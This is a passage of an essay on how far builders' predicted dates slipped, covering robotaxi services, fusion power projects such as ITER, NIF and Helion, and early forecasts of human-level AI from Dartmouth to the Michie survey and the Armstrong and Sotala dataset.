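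Tesla's robotaxi service is smaller but growing faster. Its cars had driven 380,000 miles without a monitor by late July and more than a million by 3 September, according to *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026). The total was nearly two million by the October results call. At the time of the December shareholder meeting, the service covered eight cities in Texas and Florida, according to 刘. Lambert found in October that most of its zones covered only small parts of their cities and that the cars mostly stayed off highways.

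Comparisons between Tesla and Waymo depend heavily on the measure. In the week to 18 October, Tesla's cars drove 438,000 miles in Austin with no monitor, and Musk declared that the race with Waymo "was never a real contest". Waymo's figure for Austin was 406,000, but that was a weekly average from the spring, because Waymo publishes its figures months later. Nationwide, Waymo averaged 3.9 million driverless miles a week in the second quarter, while Tesla drove 558,000 in its best week, about a seventh as many. These figures come from Lambert (2026), *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*.

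Tesla also had more vehicles registered in Texas than Waymo on 17 November, with 1,507 against 1,321. IT之家 warns that a registered car isn't necessarily carrying passengers. Hale (2026) reports in *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* that the state's list included 1,107 Cybercabs by late November, and that riders had logged sightings of 518.

On 2 December Tesla announced ten million "autonomous miles". Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not establish whether the total includes supervised driving. It probably does, because to get from two million unsupervised miles to ten million in six weeks, the fleet would have had to average about 1.3 million a week, more than twice its best week in October.

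Neither company has shown that the business is profitable. Hong (2026) reports in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo took in $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 and lost $2.05 billion, although investors had valued Waymo at $126 billion. Driverless taxis have clearly passed the capability and launch milestones. They are common in parts of a few cities, but the wide use Zimmer predicted for 2025 hasn't begun.

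### A sceptic's dates

Brooks's 2018 forecasts included three dates for driverless taxis. He said that no major US city would have them before 2022, even with fixed pick-up points and limits on weather and hours, and that fewer than ten major cities would have them before 2025. He also said that no service would let riders choose any starting point and destination before 2032, even inside a restricted area.

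Brooks's first two dates were very good. Waymo's 2020 public service covered suburbs of Phoenix. Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022, at first only late at night, in decent weather and in part of the city. Waymo reached its tenth city in 2026. Brooks's dates would have been a far better guide for investors than those from Ford or General Motors.

The third prediction looks clearly wrong, by most of a decade. Waymo's customers in San Francisco have been choosing their own starting points and destinations for years, though a strict reader might not count this because the car may stop a short walk from the exact address. Brooks was slightly too optimistic overall, but here he was much too pessimistic. He expected a long gap between a limited service and a flexible one, and Waymo closed it within a few years.

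### Why the dates slipped

Engineers and executives have given fairly consistent explanations for the delays, most often that rare events on the road never run out. Suppose a car mishandles a situation that comes up once in 100,000 miles. A 20-mile demonstration would encounter it about one time in 5,000, so it would almost certainly not reveal the problem. A fleet driving 3.9 million miles a week, as Waymo's does, would encounter it about 39 times in that week.

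In December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars were designed to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a remote worker a request to confirm this. Waymo said afterwards that so many cars did so at once that the requests piled up. Cars stood still at junctions, and the company suspended the service. A test with one car and one broken light would not have revealed the problem.

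Musk came to a similar explanation. In July 2021 he wrote that self-driving in general was hard because it requires solving a large part of real-world AI, and that he "didn't expect it to be so hard". The next year he told a TED interviewer that self-driving had given him more false dawns than any other technology. Each version of the software improved quickly and then levelled off. A builder who extrapolates from the period of quick improvement will keep concluding that the work is a year from completion, much as Kahneman's colleagues projected from their first chapters.

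In January 2026 Musk estimated that safe unsupervised driving needed roughly ten billion miles of training data because there are so many rare situations on the road. CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?* (2026) objected that Waymo was already running taxis after far fewer miles on real roads, supplemented by 20 billion in simulation. The amount of data needed may depend on the car's design. Waymo's cars use laser sensors and detailed maps, while Tesla relies on cameras so that its cars can be cheap and eventually drive anywhere. Tesla's choice makes it harder to start service in a first city but might make it easier to expand to many more, which could explain some of the difference between the two companies' dates.

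Running a taxi service takes more than a car that drives well. In October 2015 Google's project sent a blind man, Steve Mahan, through Austin alone in a car with no steering wheel. The public could not take such a ride until five years later, in Phoenix. In the third quarter of 2026 Waymo's remote staff still helped its California cars 161,824 times, about four times for every hundred rides, according to Hubbard. The cars drove nearly half their miles there without a passenger. Waymo also kept its cars off freeways for more than two months that summer.

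Tesla now faces the same kind of work. Modern Robotics reports that Tesla staff move stuck Cybercabs remotely and that the company hasn't finished the software that would let owners do so. Musk told shareholders that remote control "would be dangerous functionality" to hand to everyone on the internet. That is one reason for the slow start to Cybercab sales.

In April 2019 Jim Hackett, then Ford's chief executive, said the industry had overestimated how soon autonomous vehicles would arrive. He said the first ones would have narrow uses in fenced-off areas because the problem was so complex. Three months later, General Motors delayed Cruise's launch, saying the cars needed more testing. When Ford dropped Argo AI in 2022, Hackett's successor, Jim Farley, said profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale were still a long way off.

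Permits are the explanation for missed dates that builders mention in advance. Tesla has long told FSD buyers that full autonomy depends on both "reliability far in excess of human drivers" and regulatory approval, as quoted in the *List of predictions for autonomous Tesla vehicles by Elon Musk*. Approval can delay expansion. Waymo needed permission from California's regulator in August 2026 before it could expand across the Bay Area and Los Angeles and into Sacramento and San Diego. Regulators can also stop an existing service. In October 2023 a Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks, and General Motors ended the robotaxi project the following year.

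But permits explain little of Tesla's record before 2025. A 2017 Texas law allowed driverless cars without a special permit, so Tesla could legally have started in Austin years before it did. Musk made his 2020 forecast subject to regulatory approval, but Hudson Labs notes that the cars still needed a person to supervise them. In California, the delay is partly Tesla's own choice. Lambert writes that its cars there still carry safety drivers because the company doesn't want to share the data the state requires for anything above Level 2.

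## Fusion power: dates and results

People have been predicting dates for fusion power since the 1950s, but no fusion plant has sold electricity. Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, usually those of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. A machine has to heat the fuel to around 100 million degrees Celsius, which turns it into a gas of charged particles called a plasma, and hold the plasma together long enough for the nuclei to react.

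### Energy from the fuel, electricity from the plant

Physicists measure progress by the gain, Q, which is the energy the fusion reactions release divided by the energy the machine puts into the fuel. When builders announce "net energy" or "break-even", they usually mean a Q above 1. But Q leaves out the electricity lost in heating the fuel and the energy lost in turning the output into electricity.

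Suppose that a fraction *a* of the electricity a plant draws reaches the fuel as heat, and that the plant turns a fraction *b* of everything that comes out into electricity. For each unit of heat, it draws 1/*a* units of electricity and gets back *b*(Q + 1). It makes net electricity only if

*a* × *b* × (Q + 1) > 1

If *a* is 50% and *b* is 40%, Q has to exceed 4, and the plant also has to power its pumps, magnets and cooling. If both fractions were 95%, a Q of about 0.11 would be enough. *How to make fusion electricity without ignition*, by the fusion company Helion, argues on this basis that a machine that recovers most of its input energy can make net electricity with a Q below 1.

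Generating some electricity from fusion is far easier than generating net electricity, because the machine can still use more electricity than it makes. Selling power is harder than either, since a plant has to run for months at a price customers will pay. According to nuclear-news' *Nuclear fusion's moment of truth* (2026), no fusion experiment has yet produced more electricity than its facility consumed.

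### Two decades, or a bigger budget

Homi Bhabha, who ran India's atomic energy programme, made the first famous prediction of when fusion power would arrive. In August 1955 he told a United Nations conference in Geneva that within two decades "a method will be found for liberating fusion energy in a controlled manner". His prediction was about the whole field rather than a project of his own.

He didn't say how much energy he meant, but he added that the world's energy problems would then be solved forever, so he must have had a source of power in mind. A machine at Los Alamos called Scylla produced a little fusion in hot plasma in 1958, so on the loosest reading his prediction came true 17 years early. If the milestone is a Q above 1, it took 67 years, a slippage ratio of 3.4. If it is electricity on a grid, the ratio is already at least 3.6.

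In July 1976 the US Energy Research and Development Administration published a fusion plan in which the date a demonstration power plant would run depended on the budget. The date was 1990 with the largest budget that researchers could usefully spend, and 1993, 1998 or 2005 with smaller budgets. The planners thought a practical plant might never come at the lowest level of funding.

Congress never funded the faster schedules, even though a 1980 law set a goal of having a demonstration plant around 2000. By the 1990s, adjusted for inflation, the government was spending less on magnetic fusion than the planners' lowest funding level. In 1986 the Livermore laboratory in California finished a $372 million fusion machine and mothballed it without running any experiments, because the government had cut the money to operate it.

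### ITER

Seven partners, including the European Union, the United States and China, signed the agreement to build ITER in November 2006. ITER, at Cadarache in southern France, is a giant tokamak, a doughnut-shaped machine that holds plasma with magnets. It is designed to produce ten times as much fusion power as the heating power put into the plasma (a Q of 10), but it will not generate electricity.

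When the ITER partners signed their agreement, they expected first plasma in 2016. First plasma means only that the machine has switched on and briefly held a plasma, which doesn't require fusion. In 2010 the project moved the date to 2019, and in 2016 to December 2025. The 2024 baseline, the schedule now in force, replaced first plasma with a "start of research operation" in 2034 and put the first experiments with deuterium and tritium in 2039.

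The move in the start date from 2025 to 2034 makes the latest delay look worse than it was. Under the earlier plan, engineers would have run a short test in 2025, then spent years installing the rest of the machine. Under the new plan, they will start with a much more complete machine. The deuterium and tritium experiments, which matter more, moved only four years, from 2035 to 2039.

Assembly has gone well since then. Workers installed the sixth of the plasma chamber's nine sections in July 2026, almost six months ahead of schedule, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). They lowered the seventh into place in late November, and Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) gives the second quarter of 2027 as the latest date for the last two. This is good evidence about the assembly crews, but seven or more years of other work remain before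 2034.

### The laser that was ten years late

Livermore's National Ignition Facility (NIF) fires 192 lasers at a target that holds a tiny capsule of fuel. The laboratory completed it in 2009 and planned to achieve ignition, which in practice meant a Q above 1, by the end of September 2012. Its simulations had indicated that this would work. But in the experiments the capsules compressed unevenly, and by the deadline the fuel was releasing only a small fraction of the energy needed for ignition.

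On 5 December 2022, NIF's lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules and the fuel released 3.15, a Q of about 1.5. Ignition took nearly 14 years from the spring of 2009 instead of the predicted three and a half, a slippage ratio of about 4. The result still proved wrong the many physicists who had come to doubt that NIF would ever achieve ignition. By April 2025 the laboratory had raised the output to 8.6 megajoules with nearly the same laser energy.

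NIF is a long way from a power plant. TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026) reports that the lasers drew about 422 megajoules of electricity for the 2022 shot, and the fuel released less than 1% as much energy. With lasers that inefficient, a plant that turned 40% of its output into electricity would need a Q above 500 just to power them. Ignition is therefore not the same as generating useful electricity, but the result doesn't show that laser fusion power is impossible, because more efficient lasers exist and NIF was designed mainly for nuclear weapons research.

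### Lockheed Martin and Commonwealth

In October 2014 the aerospace company Lockheed Martin announced it was developing a fusion reactor small enough to fit on a truck. The company expected a prototype within five years and a usable product within ten. Five years later it was still running small experiments, and it has since ended the project without building the prototype.

Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which spun out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2018, has come much closer to its dates. It is building a tokamak called SPARC near Boston, with stronger magnets than earlier machines of that size. SPARC should produce 50 to 100 megawatts of fusion power with a Q above 10, according to World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026), but it won't make electricity. A later plant in Virginia, ARC, is supposed to do that.

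In 2021 Commonwealth tested a full-scale magnet, raised $1.8 billion and said SPARC would demonstrate net energy by 2025. By early 2025 it expected first plasma in 2026 and net energy in 2027. Blum reported in February 2026 that SPARC would come online in 2027 (*Sam Altman’s fusion startup Helion Energy hits 150 million degree plasma temperature*).

In August 2026, Bob Mumgaard, the head of Commonwealth Fusion Systems, said SPARC was "about 80% complete" (Trabish, 2026, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round*). That month, a post on the company's blog said operation would start "in coming months", with a first plasma and then a gradual climb towards a Q above 1 (Shankland, 2026, *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*). If SPARC starts up during 2027, its ratio from late 2021 will be between about 1.2 and 1.5. That would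 be a small miss by the standards of fusion, although net energy will come later still.

Shankland gives a plausible reason why it was small. Outside experts who reviewed the early design thought the plasma would behave as expected and worried mainly about the magnets, so the company built and tested those first. Tokamaks also have decades of experimental results behind them. NIF's builders had no such record, because nobody had ever compressed fuel with lasers that powerful.

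### Helion's dates

Helion, based near Seattle, has given the boldest dates in the industry. Its machines fire two rings of plasma at each other, squeeze the merged plasma with magnets, and draw electricity directly from the changing magnetic field as the plasma expands. Most other designs use the heat to boil water and turn a turbine. In 2014 the start-up investor Y Combinator announced that it was funding Helion and reported that David Kirtley, Helion's chief executive, thought he could build a break-even reactor in three years.

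Seven years later, in November 2021, the target was still three years away. Helion (2021) announced a $500 million investment, led by Sam Altman of OpenAI, and aimed to produce net electricity from its seventh prototype, Polaris, in 2024. By May 2023 the company had dropped "net" from the milestone. When Helion (2023) announced a deal with Microsoft that month, it expected the prototype to "demonstrate the ability to produce electricity" in 2024. In July 2025 a spokesperson still expected a demonstration of electricity that year, according to S&P Global's *Helion Energy breaks ground on fusion power plant* (2025). As of June 2026, no published results had confirmed net power from Polaris, according to Scientific American's *Helion Energy wants to build fusion power on a start-up timeline*.

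Helion says on its website that it dropped the term "net electricity" because it was poorly defined and caused confusion. Neuhauser (2026) replies in *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* that the term is commonly used and means generating more electricity than the reactor consumes. Builders do disagree about which equipment to include when measuring consumption, but Helion could have kept the term and stated its own definition. Under the new wording, Polaris could succeed even if it used far more electricity than it produced.

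The Microsoft deal is a firmer commitment, because Helion faces financial penalties if it fails to deliver. In 2023 Helion said the plant, now called Orion, would be online by 2028, with a target of at least 50 megawatts after a one-year ramp-up. In February 2026 Kirtley told Blum that Helion was on schedule for "first electrons to the grid in 2028", and called the goal aggressive.

In September Neuhauser reported that Helion had removed from its website a prediction that Orion would begin producing electricity by 2028. The company now promised only "initial operations" that year, without defining them. Jackie Siebens, Helion's public affairs director, had told a conference that "in no universe" would the plant reach its full 50 megawatts in 2028. Her statement was consistent with the 2023 announcement, which had already allowed an extra year for full power. The vague wording about 2028 is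 more worrying. Siebens said that the contract requires the plant to be connected to the grid and to begin operations by the end of 2028, but Neuhauser could not establish whether that includes supplying any electricity.

By November, Helion had also moved its date for full power. The new target is the end of 2030, according to Heatmap's *What the CEO of America’s Second-Richest Fusion Company Wants* (2026).

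Critics doubt Helion's physics as well as its schedule. Karl Lackner, a German plasma physicist, disputes Helion's assumption that the nuclei in its plasma can stay much hotter than the electrons around them. If the heat passes to the electrons, the machine has to supply more energy for the same amount of fusion. Helion replies that each pulse ends before much heat reaches the electrons. John Slough, a Helion co-founder who has since broken with the company, argues that colliding the rings so fast makes them unstable. Kirtley answers that instabilities don't have time to grow and that Slough's models are out of date.

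Detailed measurements from Polaris could settle much of this, but Helion publishes very few. In 2026 Helion was building a much smaller machine to study how the plasma rings form and merge. GeekWire describes this as a sign that Helion's larger prototypes had not resolved important issues, when the company had roughly two years left to use the answers in Orion's design.

### Does the date move as fast as the calendar?

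According to an old joke, fusion is always twenty years away. If so, the expected date should move back by a year for every year that passes. Comparing an earlier forecast with a later one for the same project shows how fast the date has moved:

| Milestone | Earlier forecast | Later forecast | Years between forecasts | Years the date moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITER starts up | 2006: in 2016 | 2024: in 2034 | 18 | 18 |
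| A Helion prototype at least breaks even | 2014: in 2017 | 2021: in 2024 | 7 | 7 |
| SPARC starts up | 2021: by 2025 | 2026: in 2027 | About 4 | 2 |
| Helion's Orion reaches full power | 2023: by 2029 | 2026: by the end of 2030 | 3.5 | 1 to 2 |
| Commonwealth's first power plant supplies a grid | 2018: in about 15 years | 2026: in the early 2030s | 8 | About 0 |

The joke that fusion is always the same number of years away fits ITER and Helion's prototypes almost exactly. ITER was scheduled to start up in ten years both in 2006 and in 2024, though the later milestone involves a more complete machine. SPARC's target date has slipped by about six months for each year that passed, so the machine is getting closer.

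The date for Commonwealth's power plant has hardly moved, but SPARC, which the plant depends on, has slipped. In 2021 the company allowed about eight years between SPARC's first results and a plant on the grid. It now has at most six. A builder can keep a distant date unchanged for years by using up the spare time before it, and outsiders won't see a delay until that time runs out.

The Fusion Industry Association, a trade body, has surveyed fusion companies every year since 2021, asking when the first fusion plant anywhere will supply electricity to a grid. In 2021, 83% of the companies that answered expected this in the 2030s or sooner, and in 2022, 93% did. In 2025, most companies still expected it in the 2030s. So over those four years, the expected date did not clearly slip by a year for each year that passed.

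But the surveys are a weak test, mainly because none of the dates the companies gave has arrived yet. An answer can also slip from 2031 to 2036 and still fall in the 2030s. And the companies answering have changed, because the number of private fusion companies has doubled in five years to more than 50, and the new ones have not had time to miss a date.

Scientists outside the companies also mostly expect a first plant in the 2030s, though a less useful one. Troy Carter, fusion research director at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, led a 2021 report that aimed for a pilot plant by 2040, but he later told Scientific American that the 2030s looked feasible. Steven Cowley, director of the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, is confident that a pilot plant could make net electricity by the late 2030s. He expects such plants to need about ten years of testing, and a commercial reactor to follow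 around the middle of the century.

### Was the money missing?

Fusion researchers often answer the joke that fusion power is always decades away by pointing to the 1976 US plan. The planners estimated what meeting each date would cost, and the government didn't provide the money. This is a fair defence of the planners, because their dates depended on that funding and so were never tested.

The money might not have produced a power plant by 1998. Princeton did get the money for one large machine of that period, the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor, which was supposed to reach a Q of about 1. It ran from 1982 to 1997, and its best Q was about 0.3. A larger budget might have paid for a successor sooner, but the physics was harder than the reactor's designers had expected.

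Lack of money explains few of the other missed dates. Bhabha attached no budget to his two-decade forecast. ITER's partners have paid far more than they planned in 2006, and the project's delays came from an unfinished design, poor coordination among the partners, faulty parts and the pandemic. NIF had its lasers and its operating budget by 2009, but missed its 2012 deadline because the capsules behaved differently than in the simulations. Lockheed chose not to spend more on its reactor, although it could have.

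Lack of funding is a better defence of Helion's first date than of its later ones. Y Combinator and its partner invested $1.5 million in 2014, which would not have paid for a break-even reactor. In 2021, Helion raised $500 million and said it would use the money to complete Polaris. It finished the machine but had not announced net electricity by the end of 2024. Commonwealth also already had $1.8 billion when it said that SPARC would demonstrate net energy by 2025.

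Being late can also leave a company short of money. Helion's 2021 investors offered a further $1.7 billion if it reached performance milestones. By June 2026, total investment in the company came to $1.5 billion, according to Helion (2026), so it cannot have received the full $1.7 billion. A company in that position could truthfully say it lacked funds, but the missed milestones would be part of the reason.

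The same argument may come up again with Helion's latest date. Heatmap writes that reaching full power by the end of 2030 depends heavily on growing government support, and Kirtley wants Congress to extend a clean manufacturing tax credit that begins to phase out that year. Unlike the 1976 planners, he has not published a date for Helion without that support.

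## Early predictions of human-level AI

In August 1955, the same month that Bhabha predicted controlled fusion within two decades, four American scientists proposed a summer of research on what they called artificial intelligence. McCarthy and colleagues (1955), in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, suggested that ten people spend two months at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire looking for ways to make machines use language, form abstractions, improve themselves and solve problems that only people could then solve. They expected "a significant advance" on at least one of these, but gave no date for a machine as intelligent as a person.

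McCarthy and colleagues accepted that existing computers might be too slow and too small to simulate the higher functions of the brain, but they thought the bigger problem was that nobody could write programs that made full use of those computers. If so, human-level AI needed only new ideas, which might come in a single summer. In 1961 Marvin Minsky, one of the four, doubted that an IBM 704 computer with more memory could match people in fairly broad areas, but he still thought it possible. A 2015 smartphone is about 2.9 million times faster than an IBM 704, according to *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016).

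*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) calls the Dartmouth proposal "wildly inaccurate", but says it would have looked like the most reliable estimate available at the time. It contrasts the proposal with criticism by Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher outside the field, who turned out to be much closer to the truth. John McCarthy, the proposal's lead author, said in 2006 that the workshop had disappointed him mainly because "AI is harder than we thought".

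### Four predictions for 1967

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, with a colleague, had written a program that found proofs of mathematical theorems. On 14 November 1957, Simon spoke at a banquet for operations researchers in Pittsburgh and made four predictions for the next ten years. He and Newell published the talk in *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). The predictions were about what any computer would do, not only the two men's own programs.

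| Prediction for November 1967 | When it came true | Slippage ratio |
|---|---|---|
| A computer is the world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | May 1997, if beating the champion is enough | About 4 |
| A computer discovers and proves an important new mathematical theorem | 1996 at the earliest, depending on what counts as important | At least 3.9 |
| A computer writes music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | No agreed date; perhaps 1997 | About 4 |
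| Most theories in psychology take the form of computer programs, or of statements about such programs | Not yet | At least 6.9 |

Only the chess prediction has a clear date. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) points out that IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov over six games, benefited from many doublings in computing power since the 1957 talk.

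In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for about sixty years. Few people outside the specialty had heard of it, so a reader who wants a famous theorem would choose a later date. Someone who insists on the word "discovers" could also object, because people had already stated the conjecture.

Simon's prediction about music must have looked the safest. He told the banquet that a computer at the University of Illinois was already composing, and that a competent judge had found the result aesthetically interesting. Forty years later, an audience at the University of Oregon mistook a piece by David Cope's composing program for Bach, but Simon's prediction concerned the judgment of critics.

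In his email exchange with Rapaport, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), Simon called his four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons. He may have cared more about the direction than the dates, but anyone who had planned around his date of 1967 would have waited three more decades just for a computer to become chess champion.

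Chess mattered to early AI researchers because many of them thought that understanding how to play it well would explain human thinking in general. But Deep Blue could do almost nothing except play chess when it beat the world champion in 1997. Even a forecaster who had predicted the year correctly would have been wrong to expect the win to explain human thinking.

Simon had warned the banquet audience that successful programs of this kind "are still very few". His examples included one that learned to tell the letter A from the letter O and one that played a fair game of checkers. A 1982 article in *Fortune*, which Muehlhauser quotes, described the "first-step fallacy" of assuming that success with a simple system is a first step towards a practical, intelligent machine. When researchers tried to take the next step, the number of possibilities the program had to search usually grew too fast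 for any computer to handle.

### Simon's twenty years and Minsky's generation

Simon also predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". People often quote this from his 1965 book, but Muehlhauser traces it to 1960, which moves the deadline from 1985 to 1980. No machine can yet do all the work a person can, so the slippage ratio from 1960 is at least 3.3.

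Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep their greatest comparative advantage in work such as operating earth-moving equipment, solving some unusual problems and serving customers face to face. But people can have a comparative advantage in a job that machines can also do. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still gains by leaving the typing to him, because her time is worth more in court. Simon could therefore have believed that machines would be able to do everything and that people would still have jobs. The passage makes his economic forecast more modest, but it doesn't clearly limit what he expected machines to be able to do.

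Minsky was vaguer about dates. In 1961, aged 33, he said that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". He died in 2016, before any had done so. In a 1967 book, he wrote that he was convinced that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the deadline fell between 1992 and 1997, and the prediction failed. If the AI systems of 2026 are judged to meet it, the ratio of actual to predicted time is 2 to 2.4.

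The most extreme prediction attributed to Minsky is probably not his. In November 1970 *Life* magazine published an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a robot at Stanford. Darrach quoted Minsky as expecting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky vehemently denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, said that many of its direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and wrote that the machine could explore the moon for months on its own, although it could barely get down a straight corridor.

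Minsky said much later that he had agreed with McCarthy, who thought an intelligent system might take anywhere from four to four hundred years to build. McCarthy was giving colleagues a similar range by 1972, but Muehlhauser found no record of Minsky endorsing it before 1981. Minsky was much more confident in his 1967 book, so he may have remembered himself as more cautious than he was. Even so, the *Life* quotation should not be counted as a builder's predicted arrival date.

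Other scientists of the period were doubtful. Claude Shannon, another of the four Dartmouth proposers, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. At a 1961 panel, Minsky said he would bet that a computer could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, replied that these were nice bets, "but how long do we have to wait?"

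### What computer scientists told Donald Michie

Donald Michie, who ran a machine intelligence department at the University of Edinburgh, first gave his questionnaire to a small meeting on Lake Como in June 1972, according to Powell's (2023) archival research in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*. Michie then sent it to 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. One of his questions was how many years it would take to build a computer with the intelligence of an adult human.

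About 27% of respondents expected human-level AI within twenty years, 32% in twenty to fifty years, and 42% in more than fifty. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* states that almost all of them expected it to take over twenty years, but that can't be right if 27% chose twenty or less.

Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, notes that the median answer in Michie's survey was fifty years, longer than in almost every survey since. Michie seems to have offered only five options, so someone who expected thirty-five years may have had to choose fifty. Still, 63 people answered, and a well-known collection of AI predictions contains only eleven other predictions from before 1980. The famous quotations come from a few men whose views may have been unusual even then.

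The fifty-year answer put human-level AI in 2022. If it has still not arrived, the slippage ratio so far is only about 1.1, compared with at least 3.3 for Simon's twenty-year prediction. These answers were cautious, although Powell describes Michie's forecasting as typical of an AI establishment known for overoptimistic projections.

The survey doesn't show that AI researchers had been cautious all along. It came sixteen years after the Dartmouth summer, and after the US government had cut off money for machine translation because the results were poor. Some of Michie's respondents may have agreed with Simon in 1960 and later changed their minds. The following year, *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973) described machines as "still remote" from intelligence comparable to human thought.

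### Ninety-five predictions and a misread column

Simon's and Minsky's predictions are famous partly because they were wrong, so a fairer test needs a systematic collection of predictions. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used 257 statements about AI made since 1950, which two researchers had gathered for the Singularity Institute, a non-profit concerned with advanced AI. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI.

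Stuart Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. He used the midpoint when a forecaster gave a range, and the stated year when a forecaster gave it a 50% chance. Some forecasters had predicted only when AI below or above human level would arrive, and he used those dates unchanged.

The predicted dates often differed by fifty years, so many of them must be badly wrong. The predictions also clustered at 16 to 25 years after they were made. This range included 21 of the 62 predictions that the study counted as expert (34%) and 13 of the 33 non-expert ones (39%). Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert and non-expert predictions were indistinguishable and that expertise did not help in predicting when AI would arrive.

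They had expected experts to do badly, because people learn to predict well when they quickly find out whether they were right, and nobody forecasting human-level AI ever had. They also argued that routine work is much easier to predict than new insights. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, because nobody in 2012 could have given a sensible date for solving it.

The comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. It did have a column for how each prediction was reached, in which exactly 62 predictions were labelled "expert authority" and 33 were not. The label apparently meant that the forecast rested on an expert's unexplained judgment, whether the forecaster's own or someone else's. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had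 misread the label.

So an AI researcher who gave reasons could count as a non-expert, and a journalist who repeated a researcher's opinion could count as an expert. Darrach, who wrote the *Life* article, counted as an expert, while Marcus Hutter, who works on the mathematical theory of general intelligence, did not. Rodney Brooks, the sceptical roboticist, appeared in both groups because the collection included more than one of his predictions.

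Armstrong then sorted the forecasters by what they actually did:

| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

People working directly on general intelligence chose 10 to 25 years twice as often as other AI researchers did, and half of the "others" expected AI to take more than 75 years. But the groups were small. The percentages are consistent with groups of 13, 22, 15 and 8 predictions, and if so, the 13% is a single prediction.

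The corrected data still show wide disagreement and a weaker form of the clustering. Armstrong still saw a tendency towards predictions of 10 to 25 years in every group except the "others". The data no longer support the claim that experts predict like everyone else. But they don't show that experts predict better, only that their dates differ from the public's.

Armstrong and Sotala also compared two groups, the 15 predictions that had already failed and the rest, and found a similar pattern. That comparison doesn't depend on the misread column, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because the failed group was bound to contain short forecasts. A forecast made in 1960, for example, could have failed by 2012 only if it allowed less than 52 years.

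### Is AI always twenty years away?

People often joke that human-level AI, like fusion power, is always about twenty years away.

AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* tests the first part on a cleaned version of the same collection. The group removed duplicates, surveys, repeated forecasts by the same person within ten years, and statements that were not about general AI. It then added some forecasts that the collection had missed, for a total of 65. If everyone had been expecting AI in the same year, later forecasters would have predicted shorter waits. The correlation between the date of a forecast and the predicted wait was 0.13, so later forecasters predicted slightly longer waits, if anything.

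The second part fits the predictions poorly. The median wait was thirty years, and only about a third of Armstrong and Sotala's original 95 predictions fell between 16 and 25 years. Michie's respondents had a median of fifty years. The earliest forecasters were unusually optimistic. All six of the very early predictions were below the overall median, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time.

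Muehlhauser counts only three predictions in the collection between 1971 and 1992, so researchers were not repeating "twenty years" every year. The AI boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that imitated a specialist's decisions in one narrow area. In 1984 senior researchers warned that expectations were too high and might lead to an "AI winter".

The mathematician I. J. Good is the closest example of a single person who kept postponing his predicted date for human-level AI. In 1962 he guessed that it would arrive in 1978. In 1970 he guessed about 1994, give or take ten years, so his date slipped by 16 years in eight years.

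The collection is a poor sample of what researchers believed. Muehlhauser traces 46 of the 65 predictions to three sources: the first AI scientists (5), a close circle of futurists from the 1990s (18), and one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012 (23). Most of the predictions are also public statements that people chose to make. When AI Impacts compared them with surveys of similar people, about half of the surveys gave dates roughly a decade later. In *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015), AI Impacts guesses that optimism among those who choose to enter the field makes the median date earlier by around another two decades.

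The seven AI researchers in the cleaned collection who made forecasts before 2000 had a median date of 1988, which passed without human-level AI. For those who made forecasts from 2000 onwards, the median was 2033 among AGI researchers and 2051 among other AI researchers, so most of these later forecasts can't be scored yet.

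## How late large projects usually run

Researchers who study large projects, such as railways, dams, power stations and IT systems, have thousands of cases, including obscure ones. From these they can calculate base rates, meaning how often projects of a given kind run late or over budget. Most of the builders in these samples already knew how to build what they had promised.

### Half on budget, one in twelve on budget and on time

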